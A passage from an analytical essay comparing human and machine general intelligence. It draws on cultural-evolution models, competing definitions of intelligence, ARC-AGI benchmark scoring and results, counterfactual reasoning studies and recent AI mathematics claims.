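Here Δz̄ is the change in average skill, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. α is how far the most common result falls short of the person being copied, so it is larger for skills that are harder to learn. β measures how much the results vary. The constant ε, about 0.577, comes from the type of probability distribution that Henrich assumed. The logarithm of N appears because the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten.

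Skill holds steady or improves if Δz̄ is at least zero, which requires

N ≥ e^(α/β − ε).

If α is 7 times β, the group needs at least 616 people to keep improving at the skill. For a harder skill, with α at 9 times β, it needs about 4,550. Tasmania had roughly 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, so under these invented ratios its people would have kept improving at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one.

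In the model, much can also depend on very few people. When α is 7 times β, only about one learner in 1,100 does better than the person they copied. A group of 4,000 produces three or four such people in each generation, and everyone else can then copy the best of them.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that the Tasmanians' tools suited their circumstances, and that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment, especially the risk of running out of food, than on how many people they have. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticised the assumption in Henrich's model that everyone copies the best person in the whole population, because hunter-gatherers often learn from their parents or other relatives. If each child in the model copied a parent instead, ln N would drop out of the formula, so population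 size would make no difference. Vaesen and colleagues also pointed out that studies of hunter-gatherers had mostly failed to find the predicted link between population size and tools.

Henrich and other defenders replied that the number of people who exchange ideas is what matters, and that it may differ greatly from the number in a census. They also had evidence from Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), who compared fishing tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups before much European contact and found that larger populations generally had more kinds. Malekula had 13 kinds for about 1,100 people, while Hawaii had 71 for 275,000. But ten cases is a small sample, and the Trobriand Islands had only 19 kinds for 8,000 people.

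Whoever is right about Tasmania, the model describes how people keep and improve a skill, which it represents as a single number. Making a slightly better fishing net raises that number, but so would finding a new principle for making nets. The model therefore helps explain how rare improvements spread and accumulate, but it can't show how many of them involve a new concept.

### Nobody taught humanity

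Every concept that people pass on must have started with people who formed it, or parts of it, without learning it from anyone else. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has often made this argument in his online essays, pointing out that humans developed language, mathematics, science and industry without anyone outside the species supplying the ideas. A theory of human intelligence that includes only copying therefore can't explain where the copied concepts came from.

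In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people's engineering achievements came from a general ability to learn. A falcon can dive through the air and a sperm whale can dive deep into the sea, but neither could survive in the other's habitat. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale. Their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so evolution can't have given people inborn knowledge of aircraft or moon rockets.

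Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works against anyone who thinks that people have only a collection of special instincts. It is weaker against Henrich, who agrees that people are remarkable learners but thinks they learn mostly from each other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate general learning with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map and can then find her way anywhere. Beth has learned something more general, but she learned it from a map that someone else made.

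*Limits to Learning* answers the no-teacher argument by saying that culture itself learns. Many people try things, most attempts fail, and the next generation copies the few that work. Some techniques probably did develop this way, without anyone understanding them, much as participants made a wheel roll faster without being able to explain why. This account is less convincing for Maxwell, who reached his new term by reasoning about a model rather than by trying equations at random until one predicted the speed of light.

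According to *Limits to Learning*, it is also "vastly likely" that a given reader has invented none of the behaviours that make her seem more intelligent than a chimpanzee. That could be true of nearly every reader even if people invented all those behaviours. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance, over a lifetime, of forming a useful concept that is new to the world, about 8,000 of 8 billion people would form one. Someone who knows 150 people would have only about a 0.015% chance of knowing one of them.

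With the same chance per person, an isolated band of 500 people would produce one new concept every 2,000 generations on average, or every 50,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. This may partly explain why people with modern brains went so long without algebra. The real chance depends on what people already know and how much time they have to think, so it has surely changed over history.

Even if only one person in a million generates a new concept, the ability to do so could be much more common. Suppose one person in 1,000 meets a problem that no existing concept can solve, one in 100 of those has the knowledge and time to work on it properly, and one in 10 of those succeeds. Then one person in a million succeeds overall, although 10% of those who make a serious attempt do. The number of successes would be the same if everyone made a serious attempt and one in a million succeeded,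 so historians would have to count the people who tried to tell the two cases apart.

Simultaneous discoveries give some idea of how often people who are equipped to solve a problem do so. In 1964, François Englert and Robert Brout, then Peter Higgs, and then a group of three other physicists published versions of the mechanism that explains why some particles have mass. If 300 theorists in the world were equipped to solve that problem, which is only a guess, 2% of them did, which is 20,000 times the one-in-a-million rate. All six had first spent years learning physics from other people.

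## What it means to use humans as the measure of general intelligence

According to this argument, we shouldn't deny that an AI system is general merely because it lacks an ability that most people seldom show. But the six physicists who explained how some particles get mass showed such an ability, so the conclusion depends on which people we compare the system with.

### Four human standards

"Human-level" can mean the level of a typical person, an expert, the best person in each field, or a society working for centuries. Suppose a system has read everything published up to 1850 and can apply every idea in those texts as well as anyone, but can't form a new one.

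The system does very well against a typical person of 1850, who couldn't have explained why a compass needle moves when someone switches on an electric current nearby. It also matches an expert, such as an engineer working out how many battery cells a telegraph line needs.

No individual matches the best person in every discipline. Michael Faraday, for instance, couldn't do Carl Friedrich Gauss's mathematics. The system can do Gauss's mathematics and explain all of Faraday's published experiments, but it fails to match Faraday if that includes his work developing the idea of a physical field. It falls much further short of a society, because by 1950 physicists had the electromagnetic field, relativity and quantum mechanics, while the system would still be applying the physics of 1850.

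People easily switch between these standards. Someone who says a machine isn't general because it has discovered nothing like relativity is comparing it with Einstein or a whole society, and hardly any person is general by that standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the two in 2014, when he expected a machine to reach a "human baseline" first and the combined intellect of humanity later (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Chollet also recognises that people who pool their efforts over time are more general than any one of them, though he calls the gain incremental. Incremental gains can add up to a great deal over a century, as they did in physics.

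Comparing one system's work in an afternoon with a century of work by millions of people would be unfair. A fairer test would let many copies of the system work for a long time and build on each other's results.

### Achieving goals or learning efficiently

The verdict also depends on what "general intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the best-known definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent can be a person, an animal or a program. They also state the definition as a formula:

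Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

Suppose there were only three environments: two simple games and chess, which take 3, 5 and 10 bits to describe. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) A learner that earns 0.6 in each simple game and nothing at chess scores 0.6 × 2⁻³ + 0.6 × 2⁻⁵, or about 0.094. A program that earns 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Legg and Hutter similarly rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Nobody can calculate the exact scores,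 because no program can compute K for every environment.

The formula has no term for where an agent's abilities came from. The volunteer who learned about bottlenecks from a teacher scores the same as someone who worked the idea out alone, or a machine that learned it from text, if all three behave alike from then on.

Legg and Hutter treat culture as part of an agent's environment, and most of the environments in their formula for intelligence have no teachers or libraries. A person who depends on other people for each new concept would do badly in those environments. The formula therefore fully counts the concepts she already has but gives little weight to her ability to learn more from others.

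Legg and Hutter also write that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. They see intelligence as learning as fast as the problem allows. Their formula doesn't fully capture this distinction, because an agent that starts with the right knowledge earns rewards sooner and scores higher. Pei Wang's rival definition, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), is that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

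Chollet builds what a system already knows into his definition. For him, a system's intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", judged "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes

difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty against the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that information that the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share that the system can't get from its starting state and the simplest solution to the training cases.

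Suppose two volunteers end up running the clinic equally well. Anna has never heard of bottlenecks. Her priors are 0.2, her experience is 0.3 and the difficulty for her is 0.4, so she scores 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Ben has managed queues before. His priors are 0.7, his experience is 0.1 and the difficulty for him is 0.2, so he scores 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Ben needed less training, but he showed less intelligence in Chollet's sense because he already had most of the solution.

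If people's skills rest mainly on concepts learned from others, their everyday successes overstate their intelligence on this definition. Chollet applies the point mostly to machines. He argues that nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must be good at acquiring skills, whereas engineers can give a machine skill through built-in rules or unlimited training data. But people also get some of their skill from good teachers and books of past games. Their own learning still matters, since most people who read those books don't become grandmasters.

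To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wants tests that draw only on innate knowledge, such as the core knowledge of objects and small numbers that Spelke describes. The tests should avoid words and even learned symbols such as arrows. He designed ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, this way. But a test without words may still draw on what people learn from others. Fox and Mitchum's work on Raven's Matrices suggests that later generations have learned a better way to approach abstract patterns.

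*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as a sign of intelligence but suggests that the everyday notion includes more than that. We don't usually think a doctor becomes less intelligent as she gains experience, even though she learns less from each new case.

### Whether people are general

Both definitions allow intelligence to come in degrees, but the argument about fair standards depends on the assumption that people have enough of it to count as general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, claim instead that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way".

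Goldfeder and colleagues discuss two common reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an average educated adult can do many things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both are circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans have it.

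They answer the first reason by pointing out that an average adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. This is true, but they are judging a typical person by the standard of the best person in each field.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger reply to the second reason. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, has adapted to chess about as far as a person can. Yet computers play much better, and writing a program that beats him isn't particularly hard. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They think people adapt extremely well to the kinds of tasks that mattered in evolution and poorly to many others.

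They report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk accused them of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. On this view, the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is. (A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and some Turing machines can run any program.) Given enough time, memory and data, a person could learn anything computable.

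Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain could in principle run any program, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, suppose 30 on/off switches control a light. The switches have about a billion possible settings, and almost every rule for which settings turn on the light has no description much shorter than a list of the answers for every setting, so nobody could learn it.

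But no machine of practical size could learn all such rules either, and hardly anyone would want it to. If being general required that, nothing would qualify. People use "general" more loosely elsewhere. A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of illnesses but doesn't do brain surgery. Chollet uses the word this way when he describes people as general only "in a limited sense", a phrase Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms.

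The Turing machine comparison has another weakness that matters more here, which is that it leaves out who writes the programs. In a comment on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, Kenny Easwaran noted that a machine that can run any program usually runs it more slowly than the machine it imitates, and that the intelligence may be in the program. A person with enough paper could follow written instructions for almost any calculation, but somebody has to write them. If people get most of their "programs" from their culture, their ability to run them doesn't show that they could have written them.

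Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming for generality. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo people at anything people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. If people aren't general, it is unfair to require machines to match people before calling them general, but only because neither people nor machines would then be general. We would still need to know whether a machine can learn what people can, including how to form a concept that nobody gave it.

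### Whether general intelligence requires great discoveries

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, take the opposite view and treat people as the clearest example of general intelligence. They start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that, in their view, such a system doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass people.

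They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in writing. Another group at UC San Diego had found in 2025 that people taking part in such a test judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The next level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would exceed what we require of individual people. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

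The argument that general intelligence doesn't require great discoveries makes sense if the standard is a typical person or even an expert. Most physicists never revolutionise physics, but they are still generally intelligent. Generating a concept is much easier than making a revolutionary breakthrough, because the concept only has to be new to the person who forms it. A child who noticed for herself that adding two odd numbers always gives an even number wouldn't revolutionise mathematics, but she might have formed a concept. We can therefore stop requiring great discoveries and still require that a system be able to form its own concepts.

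The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, also on Daily Nous, that good answers aren't enough to show intelligence. A large enough look-up table could hold a suitable reply to every possible conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table would be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says his example only has to show that intelligence and good answers are different things.

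He also denies that judging people and machines differently on the same answers is biased. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple is real, but she would need to look more closely if she knew that many people were making convincing fakes. Similarly, knowing that an answer came from an unaided human brain is relevant evidence about the process that produced it.

A language model is far too small to store every conversation, so it must use regularities in language to answer new questions, and those regularities may include abstract concepts. Maudlin's example therefore doesn't show that language models are like look-up tables. But he is right that the same result can be stronger evidence about a person than about a machine. If a pupil and a language model both solve the base-nine sum, but the model's training texts contained thousands of such sums and the pupil had never seen one,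 only the pupil has shown that she can adapt a familiar method. An equal standard requires the same ability from both, though testers may need different evidence from each to establish it.

Another commenter, Will Conner, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. They may be right about intelligence, but forming new goals matters more for generating concepts. Nobody asked for place value before somebody invented it, and an oracle that could form new concepts when asked might never do so if nobody knew what to ask.

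Elisa Freschi complained that Chen and colleagues' article gives too little weight to how much more data language models need than children do. Chen and colleagues had argued that a chess master who takes ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who takes a year. That is true if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. Daniel Story thought the article's definition of general intelligence shifted, because it first defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then calls it biased to require a body, though some of those tasks involve controlling one.

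*Turing cycles* (2026) also criticises Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and considers their question a bigger problem than their answer. Easwaran questioned their starting assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention the view that nobody has general intelligence, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussions of AI. However, Goldfeder and colleagues hold a similar view and take part in those discussions.

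### Many abilities and one label

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think these disputes are hard to settle because people treat intelligence as a single scale on which every mind can be placed. By their own definition, a mind's intelligence is more general the more kinds of goal it can reach by using information, and the more environments it can do this in. This resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to combine all those goals and environments into one number.

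Suppose a person scores 2 for arithmetic, 8 for language and 9 for vision, while a machine scores 10, 9 and 3. If all three count equally, the machine wins by 22 to 19. If vision counts double, the person wins by 28 to 25. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight, so nobody has to choose a weight for each task, but one can still ask why simplicity should determine the weights.

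Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They argue that a single bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. This supports the argument's conclusion, since failing to generate concepts would be one weakness among many strengths.

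However, some abilities produce others. A society that couldn't form new concepts would never have developed algebra or electrical engineering, whereas a person who can't echolocate lacks only that skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that success on one kind of task doesn't show that a system has broad abilities. A system that matches typical people at using concepts may therefore be much better or worse than they are at forming new ones.

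In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose measuring such differences directly, with a profile of ten faculties instead of a single score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

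Testers would give a system new tasks for each of the ten faculties and compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, under the same conditions and with the same tools. A system that scored below the median on even one faculty would have "significant cognitive weaknesses". By that description, most people have them too, so the standard is harder to meet than matching a typical person. If the ten scores were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 1 in 11.

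Burnell and colleagues list concept formation under learning and define it as the ability to abstract the key features of objects, events and ideas. They list learning by watching others separately, so testers could in principle distinguish forming a concept from copying one. But a test of concept formation in which people sort pictures by a hidden rule may require only concepts they already have, as Kumar and colleagues' grids of rectangles and pyramids did. Burnell and colleagues don't list creativity as a separate faculty because it is hard to judge objectively whether a new idea is good, though they include related abilities such as producing many different ideas.

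The framework compares systems with educated individuals, not with a society. Burnell and colleagues recognise that even a representative sample probably won't cover the full range of human ability. If one person in a million forms a concept that is new to the world, a sample of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including one of them. A system could beat 99% of the sample on every faculty, and we still wouldn't know whether it can form such a concept.

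### What equal standards can show

A standard for general intelligence should apply equally to people and machines. If we call a plumber generally intelligent although she has never formed a concept that was new to the world, we can't deny that a machine is generally intelligent only because it hasn't formed one either. The machine might still fail for other reasons, such as learning too slowly, and testers may need to check more carefully how it reached its answers.

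Comparing individual machines with individual people tells us little about what a society of machines could do. Imagine two populations of a million that do equally well on every test of ordinary tasks. Each member of the first has an independent one-in-a-million chance of forming an important new concept, so there is a 63% chance that at least one will, while no member of the second can form one. Tests of typical members wouldn't reveal this difference, although only the first population could extend what it knows. Copies of one AI system may also all fail in the same way, in which case a million copies might be little more likely to form such a concept than a single copy.

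The right standard therefore depends on what we want to know. A clinic that wants help with registration needs a system as good as a competent clerk. A government that wants to know whether AI could keep advancing science without people has to compare AI with a scientific community. It would learn little from comparing AI with a typical citizen, since most citizens have never advanced science.

The fact that people seldom form new concepts also doesn't show that they seldom can. Many people may be able to form one when no existing concept would help, just as the calculator user can still do long division. If so, a system that couldn't do this would lack an ability that people have, but if most people couldn't do it either, the system would be their equal in this respect. To find out, researchers would have to give people and machines problems that they can't solve with any concept they know,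 and enough time to work on them.

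## How people and AI systems compare on unfamiliar problems

François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that nobody could solve them by remembering an answer. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the puzzle below, 0 stands for an empty cell and every other digit stands for a colour.

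| Row | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 3 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 4 0 0 |
| Middle | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 5 0 0 | 5 0 0 | 0 0 6 | 4 0 6 |
| Bottom | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 6 |

After the first example, a solver might think that a coloured cell fills its whole column, or that it only spreads downwards. Both rules fit because the 3 starts in the top row. The second example rules out filling the whole column, since the cell above the 5 stays empty. In the test grid, the 4 therefore spreads down from the top and the 6 from the middle.

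Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 × 30 cells. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original set, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds for one from the 2025 set, ARC-AGI-2. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal. They press a key or click on a cell, see what changes, and have to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

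The rules of these puzzles consist of ideas that nearly everyone already has, such as "down" and "inside", so the puzzles don't test concept generation in the strict sense. Neither do the patterns Pitt and colleagues gave to children.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but this figure describes groups rather than individuals. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more finishers, but if every game had exactly two, the average player would finish only 20% of the games and the human figure would still be 100%.

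The LessWrong user momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their methods to get the result they wanted. I think that is half right. Dropping games that hardly anyone can finish is a sensible way to ensure that the rest are humanly possible. But the 100% doesn't measure how well a typical person does, and comparing it with one model's score means comparing that model with whichever of ten people did best on each game.

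On the earlier versions too, average human scores are well below the share of puzzles that at least one person solved. Two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, a report by Chollet, Mike Knoop and colleagues. *H-ARC*, by Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024), tested 1,729 people on the public puzzles. They averaged about 64% on the harder half, with up to three attempts at each puzzle, but 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person. On ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but the average test-taker scored 60%.

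ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency. If a typical finisher completes a level in h actions and a system takes a actions, the system's score for that level is

(h ÷ a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a player who matches the human pace on the first three levels and then gives up scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%.

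The number h is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so people who didn't finish have no effect on it. In March 2026 it was the second-best result among the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, but the Foundation later relaxed it. A finisher who took 1.5 times as many actions as h on every level would score 44%, so the average member of the public must score below 100%, even though 100% stands for "human" on this scale.

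### The current scores

AI systems now score higher than the average person on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which covers results up to 20 November 2026, lists scores of 92% to 96% for the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Specialised systems do nearly as well. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams in ARC Prize's yearly competition passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

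ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen even faster, but they depend heavily on how testers connect the model to the game. The standard scores for October and November in this table come from Faisal's news story.

| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
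| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long game. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in that set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none". Much of the 37-point gap therefore seems to come from memory. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, although the two figures came from different set-ups.

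OpenAI had complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the company's previous model solving all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Chollet responded, in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not software "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

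That distinction seems sensible, because a model's score with custom software may come from the engineer's work. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers added a hand-written strategy, but stayed at 0% on another game that the strategy didn't suit. Memory is different because the people who played these games remembered their earlier moves, and they would surely have done worse if they had forgotten everything but their notes after each click. The standard set-up is useful for comparing companies, but I think the higher score is fairer for comparing a model with a person.

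With those memory features, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI, but it did so for less than six months. Astra was much more expensive, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while human testers got about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it.

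### Whether the games were new to the models

A high score shows generalisation only if the test was unlike the training, and there is some reason to doubt that this was true of the older ARC puzzles. When testers gave Google's Gemini 3 an ARC puzzle as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct colour code. The ARC Prize Foundation infers that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. A company can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which would leave the model little to work out during the test.

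ARC-AGI-3 guards against this by keeping most of its games private and making them unlike the public ones, but companies could study the format from March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared Opus 5's jump with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the model it replaced on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't establish what Anthropic trained the model on.

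The same doubt applies to people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, most of whom had presumably played video games before. They would know that pressing keys moves things, that later levels build on earlier ones and that a shrinking bar is a bad sign. *ARC-AGI-3* says that human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge", unlike that of AI models. I don't think this can be right as it stands. None of the Sudoku beginners mastered the technique without having taken algebra or geometry, and people do much better at Wason's card problem when the cards are about beer. To show that people need less relevant experience than a model does, testers would have to ask the players about their experience with games.

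### Changing a familiar rule

Another way to make a problem new is to take something a system knows well and change one rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, the 2023 paper that tested GPT-4 on arithmetic in unusual bases, did this with 11 tasks. In one, the models had to predict what programs would do in a version of the Python programming language that numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, they had to judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. The models usually did better than chance, but consistently worse than under the normal rules.

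That study had no human control group, so it couldn't show whether people's performance would drop as much. A chess player whose knights start in the bishops' places will also make mistakes, at least for the first few games.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) added the control in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used letter-string puzzles, in which the solver sees *a b c d* change to *a b c e*, for example, and has to change *i j k l* in the same way. The usual answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves on by one. They then shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order to the solver. If *e* and *m* trade places, the order runs *a b c d m f g h i j k l e n* and so on, so *a b c d* changes to *a b c m*, and *i j k l* to *i j k e*. The rule is the same, but a solver who uses the ordinary alphabet gets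 the wrong answer.

People got about three quarters of the problems right overall and did well with both ordinary and shuffled alphabets. The three GPT models got half or fewer right, and their scores fell sharply as the alphabet became less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, so simple misreading couldn't explain the failures.

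Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved many analogy problems as well as university students. Lewis and Mitchell's results seemed to undermine this. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled problems also require keeping track of letters' positions in a list, which language models of the time did badly for reasons that had little to do with analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to count positions, it solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did.

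Someone who loses count while using a shuffled alphabet may still fully understand the analogy. But people managed both the counting and the analogy without a computer, and solving a real-life problem usually requires doing the bookkeeping too. The models in this exchange are now outdated, and their scores are little guide to how models perform in 2026.

People and models can also differ in how they reach the right answer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) suggests that a model which succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at tasks they find easy is relying on surface features. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) found signs of this reliance where models succeeded. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, they gave people and several models simple puzzles in the ARC format, each built around a concept such as "inside", and asked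 for the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on accidental features of the grids more often than people's did and captured the intended concept less often. When the puzzles were presented as images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it.

People use shortcuts too. In the rotation experiments with sounds and shapes, everyone who wasn't guessing used a shortcut that happened to work in training. People and models may simply use different shortcuts, because a person sees a shape in a grid while a language model gets rows of digits.

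Sometimes they make the same mistakes. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. A *content effect* occurs when someone's beliefs about a subject influence their judgement of an argument's logic. Consider these two arguments:

- All whales are mammals. Some mammals live in the sea. So some whales live in the sea.
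- All flowers are blue. Daffodils are flowers. So daffodils are blue.

The first argument is invalid, because the sea mammals might all have been seals, but its conclusion is true and people tend to accept it. The second is valid, but its conclusion is false and people are more likely to reject it. Lampinen and colleagues found that language models made the same kind of error and, like people, did better at Wason's card problem when the rule was realistic.

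People's logic depends on the subject they are reasoning about, so the same dependence in an AI system doesn't alone show that the system isn't general. The errors may still have different causes. Language models may have picked up human habits, as well as facts, from the text people wrote.

### New proofs and new concepts

In all these tests, somebody already knew the answer. Research mathematics is a better place to look for concept generation because nobody does.

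Jeremy Howard said that language models do badly beyond their training data, like a curve that fits its points well but veers off wildly where the points stop. He added that mathematicians had told him the same about recent AI solutions to Erdős problems, the hundreds of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They thought the models were combining closely related results that people had already found.

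*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a study from early 2026, supported him. Tony Feng, Trieu Trinh and colleagues ran Google's model on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and ended up with answers to 13. For 8 of these, the model had found an already published solution, and only 5 answers seemed to be new. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them rather than because they were hard.

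It is hard to say the same of what came later that year. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Faisal reports even larger claims, including that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Faisal's report is a short news story, which isn't enough to establish that such a proof is correct.

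If even a fraction of these results are both correct and new, models can reach true statements that their training data didn't contain. Howard could reply that the proofs still combine known methods, and he did say that such combinations can go remarkably far. But that reply would change his claim from models failing outside their training data to models recombining what they learned, which sceptics say people do too.

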